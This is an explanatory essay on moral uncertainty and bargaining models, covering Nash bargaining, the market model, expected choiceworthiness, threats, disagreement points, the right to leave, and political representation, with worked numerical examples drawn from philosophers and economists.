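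The market model works best in the case of Jane's life savings, where she is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of her money that go to the fertility programme, the contraception programme and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the following values:

- total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

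If each representative spends her half on her favourite programme, the result is worth 0 on both theories. If both buy nets, it is worth 3 on both. But whatever the other does, each does better on her own theory by funding her favourite programme. For example, if the anti-natalist buys nets and the utilitarian funds fertility, the result is worth 6.5 on total utilitarianism and −3.5 on anti-natalism. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, because when each party does what is best on her own theory, the combined result is worse on both theories.

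In the model, the representatives can make binding contracts. Since the disagreement point is worth 0 on both theories, the Nash solution maximises the product of the two values, which simplifies to (3*m*)² − (10(*f* − *c*))². Spending all the money on nets maximises the first term and makes the second zero, so Jane buys nets.

The deal changes if Jane's credences are unequal. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an early sketch of the market model, considers a similar case in which one theory has £1,000 and its opponent £1. Plant suggests that the richer side might refuse to compromise and let the other side's pound cancel a little of its work. But it would do better to offer a smaller deal, in which each side moves £1 to the cause they both value. With credences of 70% and 30%, Jane's utilitarian representative would refuse to spend everything on nets, because the fallback is worth 4 to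 her and the nets only 3. The Nash solution is then to spend about 66% on nets, 34% on fertility and nothing on contraception, so none of Jane's money works against the rest. This split is better than the fallback on both theories.

### Multiplying a theory's values by ten

If all of anti-natalism's values are multiplied by ten, its gain from each agreement becomes ten times as large, and so does the product of the gains. The same agreement still has the largest product, so Jane still buys nets. With weights, the factor is 10^p for every product, so the choice is again the same. Adding a constant to a theory's values changes nothing because the disagreement point rises by the same amount. This property is called scale invariance.

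Under MEC, the multiplication changes what Jane should do. On the original figures she should buy nets, as under the bargaining model, because they have an expected value of 3 and each of the other programmes has an expected value of 0. After the multiplication, nets have an expected value of 16.5 and contraception has 45, so she should spend everything on contraception. To use MEC, she therefore needs an intertheoretic comparison to determine which set of figures is right, but she can use the bargaining model without one.

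The market model also gives a theory no extra influence for implying that the stakes are enormous. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who can save a child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation or give to an imaginary Against Hell Foundation, which reliably converts people to a religion that she barely believes in. According to that religion, conversion saves a soul from eternal damnation. Under MEC, saving the soul can outweigh saving the child if the soul's value is high enough. In the market model, a religion with 0.1% of her credence controls 0.1% of her donation.

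Plant defends treating this case differently from a gamble on facts. He doesn't think it's a mistake to choose a one in a million chance of saving a billion lives over the certainty of saving one. But he does think it's a mistake to give up that one life for a conversion that a religion values at a billion lives, if one's credence in the religion is one in a million. Bargaining fits this intuition, but only because it leaves the treatment of gambles on facts to each theory. If a theory with most of the agent's credence recommends risking everything for a tiny chance of saving a vast number of people, its delegates will bargain for that gamble.

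An outside baseline can also reintroduce fanaticism. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in common-sense morality and 1% in a theory that recommends devoting her life to insects. Each theory assigns 1 to its preferred option and 0 to the other. If failure to agree has a value of 0 on the insect theory but less than −99 on common-sense morality, the weighted formula selects the insect option with certainty, because the common-sense delegates would lose so much by failing to agree. With the anti-utopia point, that option would get a 1% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether real cases are like this, since the answer depends on the disagreement point.

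Kaczmarek and colleagues also argue that their model makes morality less demanding. In their example, a man has saved for his dream car. He has 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give the money to people in desperate need, and 90% in a common-sense view on which he may do either. MEC appears to require him to give it all away, because only giving is certain to be permissible. In the market model, Singer's representative controls a tenth of the money and has nothing to offer in exchange for the rest. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that the man may either spend the rest on the car or give that away too. But giving everything is no worse than buying the car on the common-sense view, and much better on Singer's. Nash's second condition therefore rules out the car, so the man may buy it only if the stipulation overrides that condition, which is one of the reasons for using Nash's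 solution.

Ignoring comparisons of stakes also has a drawback. Suppose someone has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is on a par with cannibalism, and she only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Most people would tell her to skip the meat. But when she has just two options, the formula takes only a ranking from each view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two options and the anti-utopia point, the Nash solution is always the random dictator lottery. She would therefore eat the meat with 60% probability, even if eating meat were a thousand times worse than cannibalism on the second view.

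Delegates can take account of stakes if they have something else to trade. Plant suggests that in a similar case the delegates who condemn meat could get a salad by agreeing to more charity work later. Compared with other decisions, a meal can matter a great deal on one theory and very little on another, and nobody has to compare the two theories to see this. But the trade is possible only if the model includes those other decisions.

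### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the model's advice can change with the number of decisions it includes, which they call the problem of small worlds. In their example, Two Binary Choices, Jenny can either kill one person or let two die. She can also give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more than the killing, and 50% in a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters far more than the donation. The first number in each cell is the value on utilitarianism, and the second is the value on the common-sense theory.

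| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reducing extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, the theories favour different options in each, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin both times. Each of the four combinations then has a 25% chance, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision with four options, the delegates agree to let two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. So the model's result depends on how she groups her decisions, and treating these two separately is much worse on both theories.

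In principle she could avoid this by bargaining over everything she will ever do, but nobody can carry out that calculation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt want a method that gives roughly the same answer whether one takes decisions separately or together. MEC with a fixed scale does this if the issues are independent according to every theory. If the numbers in the table are comparable, Jenny would let two die, because whether she kills matters by 19 points on one theory and 1 on the other. She would choose the donation by the same reasoning, without considering the first decision.

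Plant replies that planning a life is complicated even for someone who is certain about morality, and that nobody takes this as a reason to adopt simplistic rules. His example is a student who has to choose a career and where to donate. Splitting a career between two causes usually ends badly, so the delegates would prefer to settle both questions together, perhaps with a career in one cause and most of the donations going to the other. But a person who is certain of one theory loses nothing by separating decisions that don't affect each other, whereas Jenny loses a great deal by bargaining separately over two such decisions.

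Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more precise reply, which they call decisionism and base on work by the philosopher Brian Hedden. They suggest that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. People can rarely decide today on a complete plan for the rest of their lives, but almost anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four combinations. Jenny should therefore treat her two choices as one decision, and the model then gives the better answer.

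This makes the size of the decision less arbitrary, but it doesn't help if Jenny learns about the two choices at different times. Suppose she has to decide on Monday whether to kill and has no idea that she will have a million dollars to give away on Tuesday. On Monday she can form only two plans, so under the model she should toss a coin, and on Tuesday she should toss a coin again. In the version of the market model without lotteries, a tie makes both options permissible. She may then kill one person on Monday and give the money to homeless people on Tuesday, which is worth −9 on both theories. Ignorance of the future often makes decisions worse, but MEC with a fixed scale would have given her the best compromise without foresight.

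Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that MEC lacks this advantage when it rescales the theories for each decision. If Jenny treats the best and worst options in each decision as equally far apart on both theories, her separate decisions are ties again.

### Plans that are worse on every theory

Bargaining also has problems when the agent's credences change between decisions. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an agent who has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a new argument that will favour one of them, raising her credence in it to 60%. She will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both.

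Under "my favourite theory" she takes the bold option whichever theory the argument favours. If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so her policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 according to that theory. The same is true of the second theory. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 on both, so she can see before reading the argument that her policy is worse whichever theory is correct. Gustafsson shows that the Borda rule and the versions of MEC that rescale theories over the available options have the same fault. It also occurs in a more complicated example, even though her stakes there don't depend on which theory the argument favours.

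He doesn't discuss Nash bargaining, but his example also counts against it. With the anti-utopia point, the agent takes the bold option with a probability of 60% once she has read the argument. Before she reads it, that policy is worth 3.64 on each theory, still less than the safe option's 4. If the disagreement point is instead an outside baseline worth 0 on both theories, the formula selects the safe option and avoids the problem. But the problem returns if the bold option is worth 9 on the favoured theory instead of 5. The formula then gives the bold option a probability of only 48%, and the policy is worth about 4.9 on each theory, while always choosing the bold option would be worth 5.8.

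The delegates could prevent this by agreeing on a plan before the agent reads the argument, since they would all prefer the better policy. Gustafsson objects that sticking to the plan would require the agent to ignore moral evidence she has since acquired, and that there seems to be no reason to privilege the time when she made the plan over later times. Decisionism doesn't settle this, because she can decide on the whole plan before reading the argument and decide again afterwards.

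MEC avoids such sequences as long as the agent keeps the same exchange rate between the theories. Gustafsson thinks any particular rate is arbitrary, but he concludes that MEC might still be the best approach because even an arbitrary rate keeps the agent's decisions consistent with each other.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt became less critical of bargaining between their 2019 draft and the version published in 2024. In the draft, they tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of MEC for two main reasons. One was the problem of small worlds. The other was that the formula treats dividing a budget as no better than tossing a weighted coin for all of it, and they doubted that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin. However, they thought that bargaining's greater resistance to fanaticism might be a reason to disagree with their ranking. In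 the published version, they leave open which approach is better.

The version of MEC in that comparison rescales the theories, for example by equalising their variance. If it measures variance over the options at hand, Gustafsson's argument applies to it as well as to bargaining. To avoid his sequences by using MEC, an agent has to fix an exchange rate between her theories and keep to it, but bargaining was supposed to make such comparisons between theories unnecessary.

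## Threats and the right to leave in bargaining between people

When the delegates represent people, failing to agree has real consequences. Somebody controls the fund's account, and some of its owners may be able to block a payment or leave with part of the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt could choose a disagreement point for theories by asking which disagreement point gives satisfactory advice, but anyone who applies their formula to people has to find out who controls what. People also make the laws and contracts that settle this, and they can change their own position by making threats, so a disagreement point that accurately describes what would happen without an agreement may still be unfair.

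### What the thirty can fall back on

Suppose, as before, that the value of each option is proportional to the money it receives, and that unspent money is worth 0 on both scales. If the thirty supporters of Q may leave with their share, they will spend it on the campaign against factory farming, and the seventy will spend the rest on poor households. This fallback is worth 0.7 on P's scale and 0.3 on Q's. If leaving costs the thirty half their share, perhaps in legal fees, the fallback is worth only 0.15 on Q's scale. If the bank freezes their share until everyone agrees, the fallback is worth 0 on Q's scale.

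The table shows which agreement the weighted Nash formula selects in each case, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two groups.

| What happens if talks fail | Fallback (P, Q) | Agreement | Value on P's scale | Value on Q's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thirty leave with their whole share | (0.7, 0.3) | 71% C, 29% A | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The thirty leave with half their share | (0.7, 0.15) | 58% C, 42% A | 0.88 | 0.47 |
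| The bank freezes the thirty's share | (0.7, 0) | 45% C, 55% A | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| The seventy control the whole fund | (1, 0) | A | 1 | 0 |

The thirty have nothing to fall back on if the bank freezes their share or if the seventy control the whole fund. The thirty can still bargain in the first case, because the seventy need their signature to release the money and will make concessions to get it. In the second case, the seventy can choose option A without asking anyone.

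As long as the seventy can fall back on exactly their own share, the value of the agreement to the thirty is 0.36 plus 0.7 times the value they would get by leaving. Each 0.1 reduction in that value lowers what the thirty get from the agreement by 0.07, even though nobody leaves. It also raises what the seventy get by a little under 0.02 on their own scale, so the seventy have a reason to make leaving worse for the thirty.

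### Choosing threats before bargaining

Nash took the disagreement point as given in his 1950 paper, but in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) he let the two parties choose it. Each party first announces a threat, which is what it will do if they reach no agreement. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there. Each party can work out which agreement would follow from any pair of threats, so it chooses its threat to get a better agreement for itself. Nash assumed that the parties have to carry out their threats if talks fail. Otherwise neither would have much reason to believe the other, because carrying out a threat usually hurts both sides.

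Suppose each group controls its own share of the fund, with 70 units for the seventy and 30 for the thirty. The seventy could threaten to spend 10 units on advertisements for meat producers, which would completely cancel the effect of the campaign against factory farming. The thirty could threaten to spend 10 units on a lawsuit that would tie up 20 of the seventy's units.

| Threats | Fallback (P, Q) | Agreement (P, Q) |
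|---|---|---|
| None | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.858, 0.570) |
| Advertisements only | (0.6, 0) | (0.880, 0.480) |
| Lawsuit only | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.815, 0.740) |
| Both | (0.4, 0) | (0.820, 0.720) |

Each group does better by making its threat, whatever the other does. Both therefore threaten and then agree on a 90% chance of C and a 10% chance of A, without anyone buying an advertisement or filing a lawsuit. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, point out that the best threats in Nash's model have maximin and minimax properties. Here, the seventy's threat guarantees them at least 0.82 whatever the thirty do, and the thirty's threat prevents the seventy from getting more.

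This exchange raises the smaller group's result from 0.57 to 0.72. Taking 0.1 off the larger group's fallback raises that result by 0.12, while taking 0.1 off the smaller group's own fallback lowers it by only 0.07. So bargaining with threats doesn't always favour the larger group.

Committing to a threat always carries a risk. If talks break down after both groups have committed themselves, they get 0.4 and 0 instead of the 0.7 and 0.3 they would have had without any threats. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how bargainers make such commitments. The scientific background to his 2005 Nobel Prize gives the examples of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops, a firm that sends a manager with limited powers to negotiate, and a politician who makes public promises that would be embarrassing to break. These tactics win concessions only if the bargainer cannot undo the commitment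 or would lose a lot by doing so. If both sides make irreversible commitments that conflict, both may lose.

Delegates who must follow instructions are much like the manager with limited powers. The thirty could instruct their delegates to accept only C. The seventy would then get 0.8 by accepting C and their fallback of 0.7 by refusing, so they should give in. But the seventy could also forbid their delegates to accept anything better for Q than 60% A and 40% C. That mix is worth 0.32 to the thirty, slightly more than their fallback. If both groups give these instructions, their delegates can't agree on anything.

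Kaczmarek and colleagues set such tactics aside when they imagine real people at their flooded mine. The two views belong to the philosophers Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan, and Kaczmarek and colleagues can't imagine either of them refusing to change course. Leaving both shafts open is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's. Suppose Kagan irreversibly commits himself to blocking the giraffes' shaft. If Singer starts blocking the canaries' shaft, every animal dies, which is worth 0 on both views. If he helps Kagan, the result is worth 10 on both. Singer should therefore help, which leaves Kagan 2 points better off than if both shafts had stayed open. If Singer has already committed himself irreversibly to blocking the canaries' shaft, all the animals die.

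Nash's parties meet only once, so something outside the model has to force them to carry out their threats. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend his approach to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can make contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting. A parliament that meets every year is more like their model than Nash's, because if a group backs down one year, the others may not believe its threats the next.

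### Whether a threat can earn a fair share

Even if Nash's model correctly predicts what two groups will agree on, the agreement may not be fair. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite tried to connect bargaining and fairness in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). In his example, two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, want to practise music at the same time of day and can hear each other through the wall. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet. Each would most like to play alone, but Matthew would rather they both play than neither, while Luke would rather neither play than both. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, which would hurt Luke more than Luke could hurt him. Braithwaite concluded that a fair division would give Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

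Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objects that Matthew gets more evenings only because noise bothers him less, and writes, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He supposes instead that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and that Luke plays violin sonatas. Braithwaite's analysis would then make it fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked.

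Rawls thinks the mistake is to start from a particular dispute and treat everyone's preferences and relative positions as given. He would instead have people first agree on principles for judging complaints, which then bind them in future cases they can't foresee. Someone who is the drummer in this dispute may be the violinist in the next, so he has a reason not to propose that threats should count. Rawls compares this to designing a practice in which your enemy will assign you your place. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he added that a fair agreement on a society's basic principles has to remove the bargaining advantages people have accumulated through history and luck.

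One could reply that the strong have no reason to keep an agreement that gives them less than they could get by refusing it. Philosophers since Thomas Hobbes have defended versions of this view, on which justice consists of terms that leave everyone better off than they would be with no agreement. Brian Barry argued against this tradition in *Theories of Justice* (1989). People usually think justice matters most when power is very unequal, but on this account the weak are then owed the least. If the seventy control the whole fund, the thirty have nothing to trade, so an arrangement that gives them nothing meets the standard of mutual advantage. Defenders of mutual advantage may be right about which agreements will last without enforcement, but Barry's argument is that the thirty could have a just complaint even about an arrangement that lasts forever.

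### Three repairs

David Gauthier tried to keep the idea of mutual advantage without rewarding coercion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tells a story about masters who realise they spend a great deal on guards and whips. They offer to free their slaves if the slaves will continue to serve voluntarily, which would make both sides better off. The slaves accept, but once free they see no reason to go on serving, because the bargain had seemed reasonable only in comparison with being coerced.

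Under Gauthier's solution, people may not start bargaining with anything they gained by making others worse off, unless doing so was the only way to avoid becoming worse off themselves. If each of the hundred owns a hundredth of the fund, this rule excludes both the advertisements and the lawsuit, and the fallback is again worth 0.7 and 0.3.

But the rule doesn't determine who owns the fund. Suppose the seventy supporters of P contributed 85 of its 100 units and the thirty supporters of Q contributed 15. If each group can take back what it put in, neither gains by making the other worse off, and the fallback is worth 0.85 on P's scale and 0.15 on Q's. The formula then selects an agreement worth about 0.93 on P's scale and 0.29 on Q's. Q's supporters therefore get slightly less than the 0.30 they would have had by leaving if each person owned a hundredth of the fund.

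A second repair starts from equal entitlements, regardless of what people contributed. Rawls similarly uses an equal division of income and wealth as the benchmark for judging whether inequalities benefit everyone. If each person is entitled to control a hundredth of the fund, the fallback is worth 0.7 and 0.3. But if each person has an equal claim to see the fund spent as she thinks right, the fallback is an even split, worth 0.5 on each scale, and the formula selects C for certain. So advocates of equality have to decide what people are equally entitled to before they can calculate what the fallback is worth.

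The third repair is to ban threats and change nothing else. Whoever enforces the ban has to distinguish a threat from an honest statement of what a party will do. One test is whether the party would do the same thing if it had no effect on the negotiations. The thirty would still run their campaign because they believe in it. The seventy would not buy advertisements for meat producers, because this would cost them a seventh of their money and do nothing for poor households. However, the test depends on motives, and the seventy could hide theirs by claiming to care about farmers' incomes.

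A ban can also hurt the weaker party. In the exchange of threats between the two groups, it would lower the thirty from 0.72 to 0.57. A strike also fails the test, since strikers lose wages and wouldn't stop work if it had no effect on their employer. Yet many countries protect the right to strike, partly because individual workers have little other bargaining power. The usual defence is that workers are only withholding their own labour, whereas a blackmailer has no right to do what he threatens. This is plausible but, like the other two repairs, depends on knowing what each party is entitled to. The formula can't determine that, because it takes the disagreement point as an input.

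### Threats against what somebody values

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider bargaining between whole value systems in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think groups with different values could gain a great deal by trading, but warn that threats could destroy much of those gains.

Threats of this kind are hard to prohibit because they needn't be directed at a person. The advertisements for meat producers would make things worse for farm animals without injuring any of the thirty or taking their property, and ordinary laws against extortion don't treat this as harm to the thirty. Even Gauthier's rule excludes the advertisements only if a setback to someone's moral aims makes that person worse off. Yet the threat works because the thirty care about animals and the seventy don't, just as Matthew's works because he minds the noise less than Luke does. Others can demand more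 from a group that cares more about preventing what they threaten to do.

The thirty could adopt a policy of never giving in. If the seventy believed this, they would have no reason to make the threat. If the seventy didn't believe it, made the threat, and felt bound to carry it out, most of the harm would fall on the animals, who took no part in the negotiations.

It is less clear that a delegate for a theory can threaten anyone. Suppose an agent divides her credence between utilitarianism and a strict view on which lying is always wrong. Her utilitarian delegates might commit to making her lie every day unless the other delegates give way over her donations. But she would have to tell the lies herself, and if talks failed she would have no reason to, since pointless lies are wrong on the strict view and probably do some harm by utilitarian standards too.

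Allowing such threats would also distort the agent's decision. A delegate for the strict view might have to refuse to make threats on principle, so theories that permit extortion would do better than theories that prohibit it. A theory that condemns many easy acts would be especially vulnerable to threats. Neither whether a theory permits extortion nor how vulnerable it is to threats affects how likely it is to be true. The agent can therefore stipulate that her delegates don't make threats, and nobody loses a power they really had. The founders of a parliament of people can't stipulate this. They can pass a rule against threats, but someone has to enforce it.

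The stipulation has to be explicit because players in a cooperative game can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements, as Kuhn and colleagues explain. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Nash's 1950 solution as a theory of good-faith bargaining, which game theorists call "cooperative". Good faith is an extra assumption, which Kaczmarek and colleagues build in by fixing the disagreement point in advance.

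A poor choice of disagreement point can have the same effect as a threat, even if nobody made one. With the anti-utopia point, the application for the rat experiment made Abdullah switch from the disease programme to cash. The switch lowered the score of the theory that counts all species by 5 points and raised that of the humans-only theory by 1 point. The humans-only theory gained merely because the experiment was possible, although it ranks the experiment level with the leaflets. Matthew the drummer is in much the same position. Banning threats is not enough if the modeller then uses a fallback that only a threat could have produced.

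### Leaving and complaining

Unlike the threats above, leaving the fund is something the thirty may want to do for its own sake. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how leaving affects the people who stay. It distinguishes two responses to an organisation in decline. Exit means leaving it or no longer buying from it, and voice means staying and trying to change it. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen to people who could leave. This happens in the fund, where the thirty get 0.57 instead of 0.36 because they could take their share elsewhere.

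But exit can also weaken voice once people start to leave. Hirschman noticed that the Nigerian railways stayed inefficient even though they were losing business to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service left first, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, and public money covered the lost revenue.

Something similar could happen in the fund. Suppose the fifteen most committed supporters of Q leave with their 15 units and spend them on the campaign. The other fifteen stay and bargain with the seventy over the remaining 85 units, but with only about 18% of the weight. The formula gives them an agreement worth about 0.27 on their scale, measured over the smaller fund. Counting both pots of money, the result is worth about 0.38 on Q's scale and 0.79 on P's. Both figures are lower than the 0.57 and 0.86 they would have got if everyone had stayed, so the right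 to leave helped the thirty only as long as they didn't use it.

With more than two groups, several could also leave together. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash bargaining to cases in which every possible coalition can make a threat. They require these threats to be consistent, meaning that smaller coalitions constrain a coalition containing them in the same way that it constrains the whole group. Under a standard condition on the available outcomes, each coalition can threaten only the ordinary Nash agreement that its members would reach among themselves. A small group's position in a parliament therefore depends on which partners it could leave with, as well as on what it could do alone.

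### Is the freedom to leave enough?

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick bases a whole society on the freedom to leave. He imagines that people can create any community they like, and that everyone in it is equally free to leave and create another. A community lasts only if none of its members would prefer one that they could join or found. No community can exploit a member in this model, because another would offer her better terms. Nozick concludes that the real-world counterpart is a framework in which many communities coexist. Some might restrict their members severely, but all members would be free to leave.

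If the hundred owners of the fund followed this model, they might not need a parliament, because each group could take its money and pursue its own view. That would give the groups 0.7 and 0.3, but both can do better with an agreement that includes C. The framework also gives most to people whom others want as members. Somebody with nothing to offer may find that no community will take her in, even though she is free to leave any of them.

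Chandran Kukathas defends a similar society in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He bases it on freedom of association, so he thinks outsiders should tolerate groups that treat their own members illiberally, provided those members are free to leave. Members can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving, just as an executive who would lose a fortune by resigning is still free to resign.

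But bargaining depends heavily on what people can take with them when they leave. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a Hutterite colony after they joined another church had no right to a share of the colony's assets, because Hutterites hold all their property in common. The men could live wherever they liked, but they had to start with nothing. In the fund example, this is the case where the seventy control everything and the thirty get 0.

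Susan Moller Okin argued that leaving a group is also harder for some members than for others. In "'Mistresses of Their Own Destiny'" (2002), she pointed out that girls in many patriarchal communities receive less education than boys, marry earlier, and grow up learning that their place is in the home. As women, they have fewer ways to earn a living outside the community, and they may lose their children if they leave. The members with the most reason to leave are therefore often the least able to do so. Okin had already applied Hirschman's ideas to marriage in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), where she argued that a wife who would be much poorer after a divorce has less influence over decisions during the marriage.

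In the fund example, if the thirty would lose half their share by leaving, they lose about 0.1 in an agreement they all sign. An observer who sees that nobody has left might conclude that they are content. Kukathas can reply that outsiders have no special authority to judge other people's lives, and that they may do more harm than the group does if they try to fix this. That may be a reason not to intervene, but it doesn't make a low exit value a fair basis for dividing what the members produce together.

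Okin's argument also applies to the choice of constituencies. Suppose the thirty supporters of Q may leave as a group with 30 units, but anyone who leaves alone forfeits her own unit. The group's delegates then have a strong bargaining position, but a member who disagrees with them has a weak one. Giving constituencies a right to leave can therefore strengthen their delegates against other delegates without protecting members from their own delegates.

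### Why a theory can't leave

A theory can't take its share and leave, because it has no existence separate from the agent who considers it. The closest equivalent is a separate budget, such as the share of Jane's money that the market model assigns to each theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy divided its credence among several "worldviews", each a combination of moral and factual positions, and allocated some resources to each. The managers of each worldview's budget could then spend it without persuading the other managers.

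A theory with such a budget is less independent than people who leave. The agent can take the money back if she loses confidence in the theory, whereas the seventy can't take back the thirty's share by becoming surer that Q is false. The agent also remains responsible for everything she funds. If the thirty leave and spend their money on something the seventy think wrong, the seventy haven't done it, but Jane makes both gifts even if each of her two theories has its own account.

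### Where leaving fails between people

Separate accounts don't help people either if they face one indivisible decision. A town can't build a dam for some residents and leave the valley dry for the others. If a minority walks out of the meeting, the majority decides without it. Singer and Kagan couldn't each take half the mine, and Luke could escape Matthew's drumming only by moving house. The closest substitute for leaving with a share is a chance to make the whole decision, like the lottery ticket that Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory when an agent's options can't be divided. A 30% chance of deciding would give the thirty the same expected value as leaving with 30% of the money, but their fallback would be a gamble.

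Exit also does little for people who care about what happens outside their own group. It helps when people disagree about how to live, since a person who leaves a community no longer has to follow its rules. But the thirty object to how farmers treat animals, which will continue whether or not they share a fund with the seventy. Nozick recognised that real communities affect each other, unlike those in his model, and that parents' communities shape children who haven't chosen them. Kukathas would accept more of what happens inside other groups for the sake of toleration. Someone who believes that the victims have claims of their own may see this as abandoning them.

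The bargaining also changes if those who stay care what the leavers do with their share. Suppose the seventy think the campaign against factory farming would raise food prices for poor households, so that option B is worth −0.5 on P's scale instead of 0. If the thirty leave with their share, the fallback is worth 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 to the seventy. The formula then selects an agreement worth about 0.81 on P's scale and 0.75 on Q's, so the thirty do much better than the 0.57 they would have got if the seventy had been indifferent to the campaign.

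The thirty haven't threatened anyone, because they would run the campaign even if it had no effect on the talks. But their departure puts the same kind of pressure on the seventy as a threat would, and a ban on threats wouldn't prevent it. The same is true of two people who each hold one of Jane's two views about creating children, since they would undo each other's work without meaning harm.

### Bargaining with people in need

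Even with a fair disagreement point, the Nash solution may divide the gains unfairly between people, because it ignores how much is at stake for each person. This scale invariance was an advantage for theories, because Jane didn't have to compare the stakes across theories. But we do compare stakes between people, at least roughly. For example, we can see that a meal matters more to a starving person than to someone who has just had lunch.

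Suppose a rich man and a poor woman will receive $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. Each dollar does her ten times as much good as it does him. If each person's benefit is proportional to the money they receive, the unweighted Nash solution gives them $50 each, and it would still do so if each dollar did her a thousand times as much good.

Her poverty can even reduce her share. A poor person is often less willing to risk a small, certain gain for a larger one, because she can't afford to end up with nothing. Suppose the value she places on money rises with the square root of the amount, while the value the rich man places on it still rises in proportion to the amount. The product of their gains is then highest when he gets about $67 and she gets $33. The formula reflects her caution about gambles but can't take account of the hunger that caused it. Nash excluded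 need deliberately, because he intended the solution to depend only on the two parties' attitudes to the possible results.

A rule without scale invariance can still give him most of the money. The Kalai solution, which Kaczmarek and colleagues mention as a well-known example, in its simplest form gives the parties equal gains on a common scale. If each dollar does her ten times as much good as it does him, he gets about $91 and she gets about $9. Maximising the sum of their gains would give her the whole $100, and so would making them as close to equally well off as possible, if she would still be poorer than him afterwards. All three rules compare the two people, but only the last gives her the money because she is worse off.

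A rule that counts the strength of people's preferences favours those with extreme desires and gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's "Preference and Urgency" (1975) suggests a way to avoid this. Scanlon imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but it doesn't follow that other people have as strong a reason to help him build it as to feed him. On Scanlon's view, the strength of a person's claim depends on how urgent their interest is by a standard that others can share, so we can recognise the poor woman's need without letting every strong preference count in the same way.

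The formula can't make this distinction for the hundred owners. It would assign the thirty 0.57 whether option B fed their own hungry children or paid for a monument, as long as their preferences among gambles were the same in both cases. The seventy could correct for this by setting aside enough for everyone's basic needs before the bargaining starts. But the thirty believe that farm animals have urgent needs too, and the seventy would have to decide whether to count those needs before they could know how much money was left to bargain over.

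## Consent to the parliament and its decisions

When all hundred owners of the fund sign an agreement, their signatures are part of the reason it binds them. Most assemblies can't rely on signatures. Their delegates bargain for absent people under rules that somebody else wrote, and some of those people lose. Someone who loses could complain that she never chose her delegate, never accepted the procedure, or never agreed to the result. She may have one of these complaints without the others. For example, the thirty supporters of Q might elect their delegates freely but reject the voting rule, or accept a lottery but object to what it selects.

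### Choosing and dismissing delegates

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, distinguished several meanings of representation. Authorisation is the process, such as an election, that gives a representative her position. Accountability is her constituents' power to punish or dismiss her. Neither sets a standard for how well she does the job, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* points out. For that, Pitkin turns to the activity of representing, which she defines as acting in the interest of the represented, "in a manner responsive to them". She assumes that the represented can act and judge for themselves, so their wishes matter even when the representative doesn't simply follow them.

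Delegates for a theory fit very little of this description. Kira's delegates for the view that counts pigs but not clams get their seats from her confidence in that view, which can't elect or dismiss anyone. If they opposed the linguine out of concern for clams, they would be wrong about what the view implies, and Kira could correct them much as she would correct a bad translation. Delegates for thirty people who hold the same view have to do more than represent it accurately. If those people had started to feel sorry for clams, their delegates should oppose the linguine, even though the view itself hasn't changed.

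Pitkin found something close to a theory's delegate in Edmund Burke's idea of representing "unattached" interests. Burke thought Birmingham, which elected no members of Parliament, was still represented there because Bristol's members spoke for the trading interest both cities shared. He treated such an interest as an objective fact that a capable elite could discover, whatever any merchant or farmer wanted. Choosing delegates for their expertise is reasonable for a theory, since an expert on Kant will probably represent Kantian ethics better than a popular candidate would. It was less satisfactory for Birmingham, whose residents could not remove Bristol's members if they disagreed with them about what trade needed.

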